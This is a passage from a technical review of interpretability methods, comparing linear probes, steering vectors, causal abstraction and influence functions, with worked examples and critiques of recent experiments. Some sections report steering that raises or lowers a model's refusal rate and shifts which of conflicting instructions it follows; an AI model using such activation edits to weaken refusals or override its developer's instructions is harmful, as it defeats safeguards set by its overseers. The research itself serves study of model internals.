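| Association | Do the activations predict whether the model refuses? | Whether the model uses what the probe detects |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | Whether this is how the model normally refuses, and whether it works against new attacks |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. Which change would have made it refuse? | Whether the same change works for other prompts |

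Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one. Suppose an early layer detects that a prompt mentions explosives, and this both changes the activations at layer 16 and triggers a refusal by a separate route. A probe at layer 16 would predict refusals well, but changing the activations it reads would not affect them. Steering does support an interventional claim, but the steering vector may mix several concepts, and other vectors may work just as well. Joshi and colleagues therefore call it a "control handle". To show that the vector is the model's own variable for refusal, one would also need evidence that it works on other kinds of prompts and does not affect other concepts.

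Influence functions involve intervening on the training data instead of an activation. Two claims about how an intervention affects refusal can therefore both be true and have little to do with each other.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to find out how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. Roughly half of the claims allowed a stronger reading than the method justified. They judged a claim's strength by its verbs, treating words such as "encodes" as potentially counterfactual. They accept that some papers use such words only by convention, so the figure may reflect loose wording more than mistaken conclusions.

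They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without extra supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about the numbers inside a network. A language model computes the same probabilities every time for a given prompt, so a researcher can change one activation, rerun the prompt and see what would have happened. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can measure and change every number in a network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy. Counterfactual claims about concepts are harder to verify. To find out what the model would have done if it had not recognised a request as harmful, we need to know what its activations would have been in that case, which neither a probe nor a steering experiment shows.

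### Structure in the data and structure in the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from Apollo Research, criticises methods that study the activations of one layer in isolation. A model computes its activations from text, so they contain statistical patterns from that text whether or not the model uses those patterns. A method that looks for patterns in activations may therefore find features of the activations instead of features of the model, which are the ones the model's computations use.

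The post's simplest example is a model with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, that treats them as unrelated. If the points $(x,y)$ in the data lie on a complicated curve, the activations will contain that curve too. An analyst could find the curve and conclude that the model has learned it, although no later computation depends on it.

Sparse autoencoders can also divide up the activations differently from the model. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. Each object would activate two features if the autoencoder had separate features for colour and shape, but only one if it had a feature for each combination. Training favours using few features at a time, so the autoencoder learns the four combinations, and its dictionary has no separate features for colour or shape. Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's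 Shortform* that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations.

Labels don't solve the problem, because a label can coincide with something else in the data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine article. It could stand for "doctor", which would suggest bias, or for "male", which would not, and finding out which requires sentences about female doctors or men who are not doctors. A probe or a mean difference computed from the original text would be just as ambiguous.

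In the comments on the Apollo post, readers objected that researchers can intervene on a feature and see whether the output changes. One reply accepted that this gives some evidence, but pointed out that a direction merely close to the model's own feature would change the output too. Another conceded that the post's argument is not conclusive.

One of the post's examples suggests what would help. Ten neurons together approximate $x^2$, and the output depends on only one direction in their ten-dimensional activation. The activations alone don't identify this direction, but a reader noted that the gradient of the output with respect to the activations does, because it is a multiple of the output weights. The post recommends using information from weights, gradients or several layers at once, so its case against relying on activations alone is, if anything, a reason to combine methods.

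### Different vectors with the same effect

Even an intervention may fail to single out one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour cannot determine a unique steering vector. When $\alpha$ is small, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes the model's token scores, or logits, by about $\alpha J(x)v$. Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation for prompt $x$. The null space of $J$ is the set of vectors $v_0$ for which $Jv_0=0$. For any such vector,

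$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect. If the null space contains any vector other than zero, it also contains all the multiples of that vector, and infinitely many steering vectors do the same thing.

Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The network is differentiable almost everywhere, so that it has a Jacobian.
- The prompts are varied enough for different traits to produce different activations.
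- The rank of $J$, the number of independent directions that affect the logits, is at least one. Otherwise steering would do nothing.

The theorem states that, within the linear approximation, every steering vector then has infinitely many equivalents that are not multiples of it.

These assumptions are not quite enough. The null space has $d-\operatorname{rank}(J)$ dimensions, where $d$ is the dimension of the activation, so it contains more than the zero vector only if the rank is below $d$. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite earlier work on the low effective rank of such Jacobians to support this step. Their proof also treats the null space as the same for every prompt, but $J$ depends on the prompt, so a vector that has no effect with one prompt may have an effect with another.

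A small example shows why the rank matters. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the vocabulary contains only "Dear", "Hello" and "Hey". In models A and B, raising the first coordinate by 1 raises the logit of "Dear" by 1 and lowers that of "Hey" by 1. Raising the second coordinate has no effect on the logits in model A, but raises the logit of "Hello" in model B. We measure formality as the logit of "Dear" minus that of "Hey".

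| Vector added | Change in "Dear", "Hello", "Hey" in model A | Change in model B | Change in formality in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, −1 | 2 |
| (1, 5) | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 5, −1 | 2 |

In model A, the two vectors differ by (0, 5), which lies in the null space, so they are interchangeable. In model B, the null space contains only the zero vector, and (1, 5) makes "Hello" far more likely. The formality score is the same in all four cases, so it would make the two vectors look interchangeable in model B too.

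### Is the null space in the model or in the measurement?

Real language models also have more vocabulary tokens than activation coordinates, typically about 50,000 tokens and 2,000 to 8,000 coordinates according to Venkatesh and Kurapath. $J$ therefore has many more rows than columns, so its shape does not force it to have a null space. The residual stream also makes a large null space unlikely, because it carries every direction forward and a direction disappears only if the later blocks cancel it exactly. The rescaling before the unembedding matrix is an exception, since it makes the output almost insensitive to the length of the final activation. This removes about one direction, which differs for each prompt.

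This reasoning does not prove that $J$ has full rank, so the rank has to be measured. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead measured the covariance of the activations. Using 200 prompts, they found that the activations of Llama 3.1 8B varied appreciably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions, depending on the layer. But with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 directions of variation, so more than 95% of the space would have shown no variation in any model of that width. Also, steering along a direction in which activations rarely vary may still have a large effect. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the two kinds of null space coincide.

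They also tested steering directly in two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For each of five traits, including formality and truthfulness, they computed a mean difference $v$ and steered with it, both alone and with a random perpendicular vector added. Classifiers scored the generated text for the trait. They compared the scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average $d$ was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

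Other tests gave less uniform results. With 50 random vectors, the average exceeded 0.2 for three of the ten trait-model combinations. For truthfulness and agreeableness, Cohen's $d$ reached about 0.7 on prompts like those used to compute the vector. The paper attributes this to greater variance in classifier scores, but Cohen's $d$ divides by the spread, so more variance should tend to lower it.

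They then compared the mean difference with the first principal component of the activations. Their cosine ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's $d$ stayed below 0.27. This result could still be consistent with a single direction for each trait. For example, (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8 but raise any score that depends only on the first coordinate by the same amount. Two vectors that barely affect the score would also look equivalent.

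The effect on the logits is clearer evidence. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered with $v$, then added a perpendicular vector of the same length. They report that this moved the logits 54 to 105% as far as $v$ had. A vector in the null space would have barely moved them.

They instead emphasise that the logits under $v$ were closer to those under $v$ plus the perpendicular vector than to those under an unrelated random vector. The first distance was 0.47 to 0.73 times the second. But geometry alone could explain most of this. Adding the perpendicular vector moves the activation by the length of $v$, while replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length moves it by about $\sqrt2$ times as much, so the ratio would be about 0.71 if all directions mattered equally.

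Most of the apparent null space in these experiments comes from the measurement rather than the model. To first order, a single trait score depends on only one direction in activation space. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, changes along the 4,095 perpendicular directions therefore leave the score the same. The objection still applies wherever researchers judge a steering vector by one behavioural score. They could rule out many of the alternative vectors by comparing the full output probabilities over varied prompts.

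### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, the most developed candidate for a common standard, compares a network with a simple algorithm that might describe it. Geiger and colleagues assign a part of the network to each variable in the algorithm and then perform interchange interventions, in which they run the network on a base input but replace one part's activations with those from a source input. If the algorithm is a faithful description, the network's output should match the algorithm's output when they make the same swap in the corresponding variable.

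In their example, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks each pair separately, then compares the two results. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer handle the first pair and four handle the second. The base input is triangle–triangle and triangle–square, and the source input is square–triangle and triangle–triangle.

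| Run | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | Yes | No | False |
| Source input | No | Yes | False |
| Base input, with the first pair's neurons taken from the source run | No | No | True |

After the swap, the algorithm predicts "true", and the network outputs "true" as well. Neither input gives "true" on its own, so the network could not have passed this test by repeating its answer for either one.

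Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. At 100%, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers who study large models aim for an approximate abstraction.

A variable is rarely stored in its own separate set of neurons, so in a distributed interchange intervention, researchers rotate the activation into new coordinates, replace some of them with values from another input, and rotate back. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this approach to the language model Alpaca. Each new coordinate is a direction in the original space, so researchers can test whether a concept direction carries a particular variable. Geiger and colleagues also describe activation patching, concept erasure, sparse autoencoders and steering in terms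 of causal abstraction. Their list does not include influence functions or weight-space task vectors, so causal abstraction does not yet connect activations to training data.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that if researchers may replace the rotation with any invertible function, however complex, then any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, so the standard rules none of them out. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no two inputs give the same activation at any layer, that for every output each layer has some activation that produces it, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers.

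The proof works because each activation identifies its input. A sufficiently complex function can therefore compute the algorithm's variables from the activation and, after a swap, return an activation that produces the required output. The function, rather than the network, then carries out the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues got a similar result when they trained such functions on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. With nonlinear functions, a simple algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy even in models with random weights, which could not do the task. With rotations, accuracy in the largest model approached 100% only at the end of the model's training. The nonlinear functions failed on sentences with names that were not in their own training data.

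These results suggest that researchers should restrict the function and test it on new data. But restricting it to rotations assumes the linear representation hypothesis, an assumption that Geiger and colleagues wanted to avoid because it might rule out meaningful structure. Rotations match the model's learning more closely, which Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take as support for linear representations, though they say they cannot justify this formally. They also cite an earlier study that found many algorithms fitting the same network, so high accuracy does not show that an algorithm is the only good description.

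### Useful tools without a combined account

Some researchers would reply that none of this matters as long as the tools work. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues proposed what Joshi and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, which judges a method by its results on measurable tasks chosen to represent a practical goal. On this view, someone who wants a chatbot to flatter less can use any vector that reduces flattery without serious side effects, even if it isn't the model's own flattery direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath likewise say the limitation they describe concerns what steering vectors represent, not whether they work.

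Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that fit the test but fail elsewhere. They cite a 2025 study in which probes built on sparse autoencoders failed when the data changed. Lee, Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a refusal feature found in chat data did not carry over to web text.

A combined account may add little if developers can test a tool under the conditions in which they will use it. They need it more when they can't, for instance if a probe has to detect a kind of deception that the model has never shown in testing. They also need it when they use the result of one method to guide another, for example when they filter training data to weaken a steering direction.

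### What a combined account would need

Each of these objections implies a requirement for a combined account. The table shows which requirements come from published work and which are this report's own inferences.

| Requirement | What would fail it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| State what kind of object each vector is | Treating a probe direction as a displacement without converting it | Joshi and colleagues ask for the exact quantity that a method estimates; the extension to vectors is inferred here from Yao and colleagues' distinction |
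| Give rules for converting between methods | Separate results for one concept with no equation connecting them | Inferred here |
| State which changes to a representation the evidence cannot detect | Calling a vector "the" honesty direction when others fit equally well | Joshi and colleagues |
| Predict one method's result from another's on new data | Explaining a mismatch only after measuring it | Lee, Liu and colleagues ask for predictive claims; prediction across methods is inferred here |
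| Beat random baselines | An equally good fit to random vectors or an untrained model | Inferred here from Joshi and colleagues and Sutter and colleagues |
| Explain how the structure arose in training | A direction with no known link to the training data | Inferred here |

Some conversion rules already exist. The causal inner product relates probe directions to steering vectors, and Kreer and colleagues relate covariances to influence functions. Each rule covers only one pair, under its own assumptions, and together they do not yet connect a training document to a steering vector.

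How precisely the evidence must determine a representation depends on what the representation is used for. Joshi and colleagues argue that yes-or-no classification requires knowing the representation only up to an affine change (an invertible linear map plus a shift), because such a change preserves linear separability. Steering may require knowing only the subspace that contains the concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires knowing the individual components. Failing to give every concept a unique direction is therefore not enough reason to reject a combined account.

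Researchers have to make the prediction before the measurement and check it on prompts not used in the calculation. Lee, Liu and colleagues also want clear criteria for success or failure, and reproducible results that hold up on different data.

A study needs several random baselines because each rules out a different explanation. If random vectors of the same length work as well as the steering vector, its direction does not matter. If a probe does as well on shuffled labels, it is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. If the result also appears in an untrained network, the model did not have to learn it. This last comparison matters even for methods with readable output. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which automatic explanations of sparse-autoencoder features scored well on random structure.

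The requirement about training is the hardest to meet. It is also the easiest to postpone, because an account could correctly describe the finished model, as causal abstraction tries to do, without explaining how training produced it. But such an account would leave out influence functions, which are about training data. To include them, it would have to predict which training examples strengthen a concept direction and how much the direction would weaken if someone retrained the model without those examples.

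## Does the direction that detects a concept also steer it?

Linear probes and steering vectors are the easiest pair of methods for testing a combined account, because both give a direction in the same activation space. For example, researchers can find the direction that best detects truthfulness and test whether adding it to the activations makes the model more truthful. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) cites four papers in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour differed from the best one for steering it, and calls this the predict/control discrepancy. Experiments from 2026 show how large the discrepancy can be, and that some directions work for both prediction and steering.

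### Why the two can differ

The direction that reads a concept can differ from the direction that changes it, even when the representation is linear and noiseless. Suppose an activation stores the strengths of two concepts, $f_1$ and $f_2$, as $f_1(1,0)+f_2(1,1)$. Its first coordinate is then $f_1+f_2$ and its second is $f_2$. To raise the first concept by 1 and leave the second alone, we add (1, 0). To read the first concept, we subtract the second coordinate from the first, which is a dot product with (1, −1). These two directions are 45 degrees apart, and adding (1, −1) would raise the first concept by 2 and lower the second by 1.

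A classifier learns what to ignore from the way activations vary within each class. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ the within-class covariance, which describes how activations scatter around the average of their own class. A direction $w$ puts the average scores of the two classes $w\cdot\Delta\mu$ apart, and the scores within a class have variance $w^\top\Sigma_W w$. A good detector makes the ratio

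$$\frac{(w\cdot\Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma_W w}$$

as large as possible. Since the length of $w$ doesn't matter, we can fix the denominator and maximise $w\cdot\Delta\mu$. At the maximum, $\Delta\mu$ is proportional to $\Sigma_W w$, so the best direction is

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

This is the Fisher discriminant. If both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

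For example, let the covariance be diag(4, 0.25) and the mean difference (2, 0.5). The class means are one standard deviation apart on each axis (2 on the first, 0.5 on the second), so both axes are equally informative. The detector has to weight the second axis more heavily because its values have a smaller scale. Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse covariance gives the detector (0.5, 2). Its cosine with the mean difference is 2/4.25 = 0.47, an angle of 62 degrees.

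| | Detector (0.5, 2) | Mean difference (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the classes' average scores | 2 | 4.25 |
| Standard deviation of scores within a class | 1.41 | 4.01 |
| Distance divided by standard deviation, $d'$ | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The last row uses $\text{AUROC}=\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The mean difference is attractive for steering because adding it to the average activation without the concept gives the average activation with it. Adding (0.24, 0.94), a multiple of the detector, would raise the detector's score by the same amount, but it would move the activation only 12% of the way between the classes on the first axis and almost twice the full distance on the second. The two resulting activations have the same detector score but may have very different effects on later layers.

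The two directions are still related. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, apply a result that Haufe and colleagues published in 2014 for brain imaging, which recovers the mean difference by multiplying the detector by the total covariance of the activations. If a share $\pi$ of the examples have the concept, the total covariance is $\Sigma_h=\Sigma_W+\pi(1-\pi)\Delta\mu\Delta\mu^\top$, and with $w=\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$ this gives

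$$\Sigma_h w = \Delta\mu + c\,\Delta\mu = (1+c)\,\Delta\mu, \qquad c=\pi(1-\pi)\,(w\cdot\Delta\mu).$$

The factor $1+c$ is a scalar. In the example, with equal classes, it is 1.5, so $\Sigma_h w$ is (3, 0.75), which points the same way as (2, 0.5). The causal inner product also uses a covariance to convert a probe direction, but it uses the covariance of the token vectors.

Whether the mean difference steers better still has to be tested by experiment, because the effect of a step in either direction depends on what the later layers compute. If they computed the detector's score, a step of length 1 along the detector would raise that score by 2.06, while a step of the same length along the mean difference would raise it by only 0.97.

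### Every direction between the detector and the mean difference

Earlier comparisons, including the benchmark AxBench, tested a probe against a mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker also tested the directions in between,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

When $\lambda$ is small, the covariance has its full effect, and as $\lambda$ grows, the direction turns towards the mean difference. In the example above, the direction has a cosine of 0.95 with the mean difference when $\lambda$ is 2.125, which is the average within-class variance per dimension. This average, called $\tau$, is used as the unit for $\lambda$. With real activations, even detection needs some $\lambda$, because there are fewer labelled examples than dimensions, so the estimated covariance has no inverse.

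The experiments used three instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer a little before the middle of each. The measure for truthfulness was how much steering widened the gap in log-likelihood between the true answer to a TruthfulQA question and the best false one. The measure for sentiment was how much steering changed the log odds of positive versus negative words after part of a restaurant or shop review.

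A stronger push changes the model's output more in general, so a direction could appear to steer well only because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, the study compared all directions at the same level of side effect, measured as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's next-word predictions with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near $\lambda=\tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering worked best at $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. The mean difference itself was a worse detector, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. In Gemma, it was only slightly better than chance, at 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but adding it still changed the model's answers.

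For truthfulness, the direction at $\tau$ was the best detector but had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference. Sentiment at first looked like an exception. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction, chosen on one set of reviews and tested on another, steered 27 to 56% better.

However, the sentiment probe had used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the advantage of the intermediate direction vanished in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. They ran a similar control for truthfulness by removing an instruction that only the steering prompts had contained. The table shows the steering effect at $\lambda=\tau$ as a percentage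 of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

The 130% for Gemma comes mostly from a weaker mean difference, whose effect fell by two thirds without the instruction. Even for Gemma, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The 22% for Llama probably exaggerates the gap, because its best probe shifted from $\tau$ to $32\tau$ with the shorter texts.

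In a sweep over ten layers per model, the best region for steering was again closer to the mean difference than the best region for detection was, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness. The 60 combinations come from three models and two datasets, so they are far from independent. The order also held when Sadeghi and Becker rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it, in the four cases where rotation could reach the same side effect.

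They also tested the explanation that behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. If so, a direction's effect should equal its cosine with the mean difference times the strength that the side-effect limit allows. For truthfulness in Llama, this predicted 38, 74 and 96% of the mean difference's effect at $\tau$, $10\tau$ and $100\tau$. The measured values were 21, 74 and 100%.

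Over all directions, predicted and measured values correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 in the six combinations, but two curves that both mostly rise will correlate well anyway, so the errors are more informative. In Gemma, the predicted value for truthfulness at $\tau$ was 33% and the measured value was 64%. For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, intermediate directions steered better than predicted, so part of the push perpendicular to the mean difference must also have had an effect.

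The gap between the probe and the mean difference was smaller for a third concept, whether the model can reach the right answer to a factual question. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown" and counted how often they replied that they did not know. These replies rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where a model's wrong answers had varied between samples, compared with 2 to 5 points where it had kept repeating the same wrong answer. On the questions with varying answers, steering with the probe had 73 to 100% of the effect of steering with the mean difference.

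The order is well supported for truthfulness and sentiment in these three models, but the size of the gap depends on the concept and the texts. The probes were directions computed from a formula, and Sadeghi and Becker caution that the results may not hold for trained probes. They measured side effects only on neutral sentences, so two directions with equal side effects could still disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

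### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

If probe directions and steering vectors are different kinds of object, researchers should need to convert them differently when moving them from one model to another. Suppose model B stores the same information as model A but with the first coordinate doubled. A steering vector that adds (1, 1) to activations in A has to add (2, 1) in B to make the equivalent change, while a probe with weights (1, 1) in A needs weights (0.5, 1) in B to give the same scores.

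For real models, Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map with an offset, $h_B\approx M_{A\to B}h_A+b$, on neutral text, and a separate map in the other direction. A displacement $\delta$ goes forward through the first map and becomes $M_{A\to B}\delta$, since the offset cancels. For a probe, one writes A's activation in terms of B's:

$$w\cdot h_A\approx w\cdot(M_{B\to A}h_B+b')=(M_{B\to A}^\top w)\cdot h_B+\text{constant}$$

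The probe for model B is therefore $M_{B\to A}^\top w$.

Three models give six ordered pairs, which makes twelve cases with two concepts. In all twelve, the transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. For example, if the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.90 and the model's own probe had 0.96, the share kept would be 0.40/0.46, or 87%. The transferred mean difference kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean difference, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 cases.

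This suggests that the models are more similar in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the comparison is rough. AUROC has a ceiling, so a probe near the top can lose much of its separation and still score well. Measured by $d'$, the probes kept only 65 to 79% of their separation, and beat the steering vectors in 9 cases instead of 11. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment much worse than neutral text, which may explain some of the loss in steering. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance.

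The controls give firmer evidence that probes and displacements differ in kind. Probes moved into Gemma with the rule for displacements kept at most 17% of their above-chance AUROC. Gemma's mean differences kept almost none of their steering effect when moved into Llama and Qwen with the rule for probes, but kept 62 to 81% of it with the rule for displacements. A rotation, for which both rules give the same vector, moved probes about as well as the probe rule in 10 of the 12 cases, so the distinction matters less if the map only rotates.

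Cosine similarity poorly predicted how well a vector steered. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, but produced 72% and 70% of its steering effect, respectively. Gemma's mean difference seems to consist largely of components that neither detect nor steer sentiment but can still dominate the cosine.

### Detection without control

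In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?". From layer 5 on, a linear probe separated the two with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

They then compared a direction for detection with one for refusal and found a cosine of 0.12, which is an angle of about 83 degrees. They built both from the unembedding matrix by averaging the vectors of some hand-picked words and subtracting the average of others. The detection direction, which separated invented from real entities almost perfectly, runs from confident openings such as "The" and "Paris" to cautious ones such as "I" and "Unfortunately". The refusal direction runs from words such as "The" and "Yes" to words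 such as "No" and "cannot".

The cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families, and was the same before and after instruction tuning. Galeone and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that the choice of words did not create the result. But the two word lists overlap. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while one adds "It" and the other subtracts it. If all token vectors were equally long and perpendicular, these shared words alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. Real token vectors don't meet these conditions, so the closeness of 0.11 to the observed 0.12 may be partly luck, but using the same lists in every model could by itself explain why the values are similar.

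The steering results don't depend on that angle. The mean difference between activations for invented and real entities detected invented ones perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often, the opposite of the intended effect. The hand-picked detection direction worked better and reduced made-up answers from about 70 to 40%. Steering with that direction rotated 15 degrees towards refusal raised refusal rates from 40 to 73% on one harder set and from 13 to 60% on another. Galeone and colleagues didn't report results for the unrotated direction on those sets, and in an earlier trial with 20 invented entities the rotation raised refusals only from 85 to 90%, so the benefit of rotating is unproven.

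One direction both detected and steered output format in Gemma 2 2B, which always wrapped its JSON (a standard data format) in code-block marks. The difference between the token vectors for an opening brace and for the code-block marks separated wrapped from clean output, and adding it in the last six layers removed the marks from every answer. The softmax equation nearly guarantees this, because near the last layer a difference of token vectors both measures and shifts the odds between the two tokens.

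Even so, a direction computed from activations on the two formats was almost perpendicular to the one that worked for steering. The cosine between separately built directions was near chance both for format, which is easy to steer, and for hallucination, which is not. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine does not predict whether a behaviour is steerable. The two cases differed in whether the controlling direction also worked as a detector. Its AUROC was about 1 for format and about 0.7 for refusal. These results come from models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma resisted the steering that worked on the smaller one.

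Mean differences can fail to steer in other cases too. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied an effect from behavioural economics, in which people take different risks after a final loss than after one that exists only on paper. In Gemma 3 4B, a mean difference from 756 pairs of prompts separated final from paper outcomes on new prompts. They added it at five strengths, including a negative one, and at each strength the median change was zero for both the model's bets and its chosen level of risk.

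In both studies the direction represents something in the prompt, while the behaviour is a decision that may not depend on it. A model can represent that Norlandia doesn't exist and still answer, because nothing in its training linked that fact to whether it answers. So if steering doesn't change the decision, it may still have changed the concept. Walsh and Barkett tried to check this by asking the model directly whether an outcome was final. Steering raised the share of "final" answers from 14% to 20%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12%. The effect is weak, the test used a slightly different vector, and some prompts repeated the instructions by mistake.

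Some detectable properties may have no useful steering direction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that reuse the same layers several times, and tried to use a probe for answer correctness to make the answers correct. Seven constructions, including the probe direction, the mean difference and the gradient of the probe's score, changed the outputs but did not consistently improve them. A plausible reason is that an activation can show that the model is about to make a mistake without containing the right answer. The tests were small, one with only 12 tasks.

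The probe's own score cannot replace a measurement of behaviour. *RAPTOR* (2026) steered with probe directions, adjusting the strength until the probe's probability was about 0.9999 or 0.0001, and almost always reached that target. But adding the probe direction $w$ to an activation $h$ arithmetically raises $w\cdot h$, whatever it does to the text, so *RAPTOR* uses a separate test to judge the quality of the text.

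### Directions that do both

A probe learns from labels, but one can also derive a detector from the model's own computation. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, did this with Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images. It converts an image into a series of vectors, which its language model then reads together with the question. They asked, for example, which word best describes the colour of an object, and computed the Jacobian $J$ of a late activation with respect to the average vector $v$ of the image region that shows the object. If $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of an answer such as "yellow", its score is approximately

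$$u_t\cdot J(v-v_0)=(J^\top u_t)\cdot(v-v_0)$$

where $v_0$ is the average over the images used to compute $J$. The direction $J^\top u_t$ is therefore a linear detector. It is also the gradient of the answer's score, so among all steps of the same length it raises that score most.

They compared this direction with a trained probe and class averages, using 16 images per concept for each. Steering along the difference between two class averages is the same as mean-difference steering. The table shows how often each method identified the right colour or object from four options, and how often steering at a fixed strength made the model give the intended answer.

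| Method | Colour detected | Colour steered | Object detected | Object steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 49.4% | 19.8% | 84.0% | 21.3% |
| Trained probe | 55.0% | 26.0% | 86.8% | 9.7% |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 72.5% | 83.5% | 78.7% | 43.8% |

One construction was best at both detecting and steering colour, but for objects the trained probe was the best detector and the worst steering direction. De Senneville and colleagues point out that their method aims to match the model's answer, so it is limited by the model's accuracy, which was 82.3% for objects. A probe can use information that the model contains but doesn't use well.

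These results are also evidence against using the mean difference as a general rule. With 256 images per concept, the trained probe steered colour successfully 57.0% of the time, compared with 39.8% for the mean difference. De Senneville and colleagues also compared side effects, with the strength of each method set to give a 40% success rate. Steering an attribute such as colour or shape with the mean difference also changed the model's name for the object in 23.1% of cases, compared with 10.9% for the trained probe and 8.7% for their own method. Sadeghi and Becker found the opposite order when they held the side effect fixed. The two experiments differ in the kind of input, the layer, the measure of side effects and other respects, and it is not yet clear which of these differences matters.

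Probe directions can also steer text. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting instructions. For example, the developer's system prompt might ask for JSON while the user asked for plain prose. The model followed the system prompt in only 10% of such conflicts. Its activations predicted which instruction it would follow. A covariance-adjusted direction was right 97% of the time, a trained probe 92% and a mean difference 81%. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the wording style reached 80%, so the mean difference barely improved on it.

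The steering direction was the average of four probe directions, each trained on a different conflict. Adding it raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%, not counting garbled answers. The covariance-adjusted direction, which separated the classes best, reached only 15.6%. At a somewhat lower steering strength, single probes reached 11 to 26%, and their average reached 39.5%.

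Averaging may help because each probe contains a shared direction and correlations specific to its conflict. If the two parts are equally long, and the specific parts of the four probes are perpendicular to each other, a single probe has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared direction and the average of four has 0.89. Balp-Straffon and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They didn't steer with the mean difference either, so the experiment shows that probes can make good steering vectors, but not that they steer better than the mean difference. The experiment covers one model, and the average had almost no effect in two of the eight versions of the conflicts.

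### Which views gain, and a test that could decide

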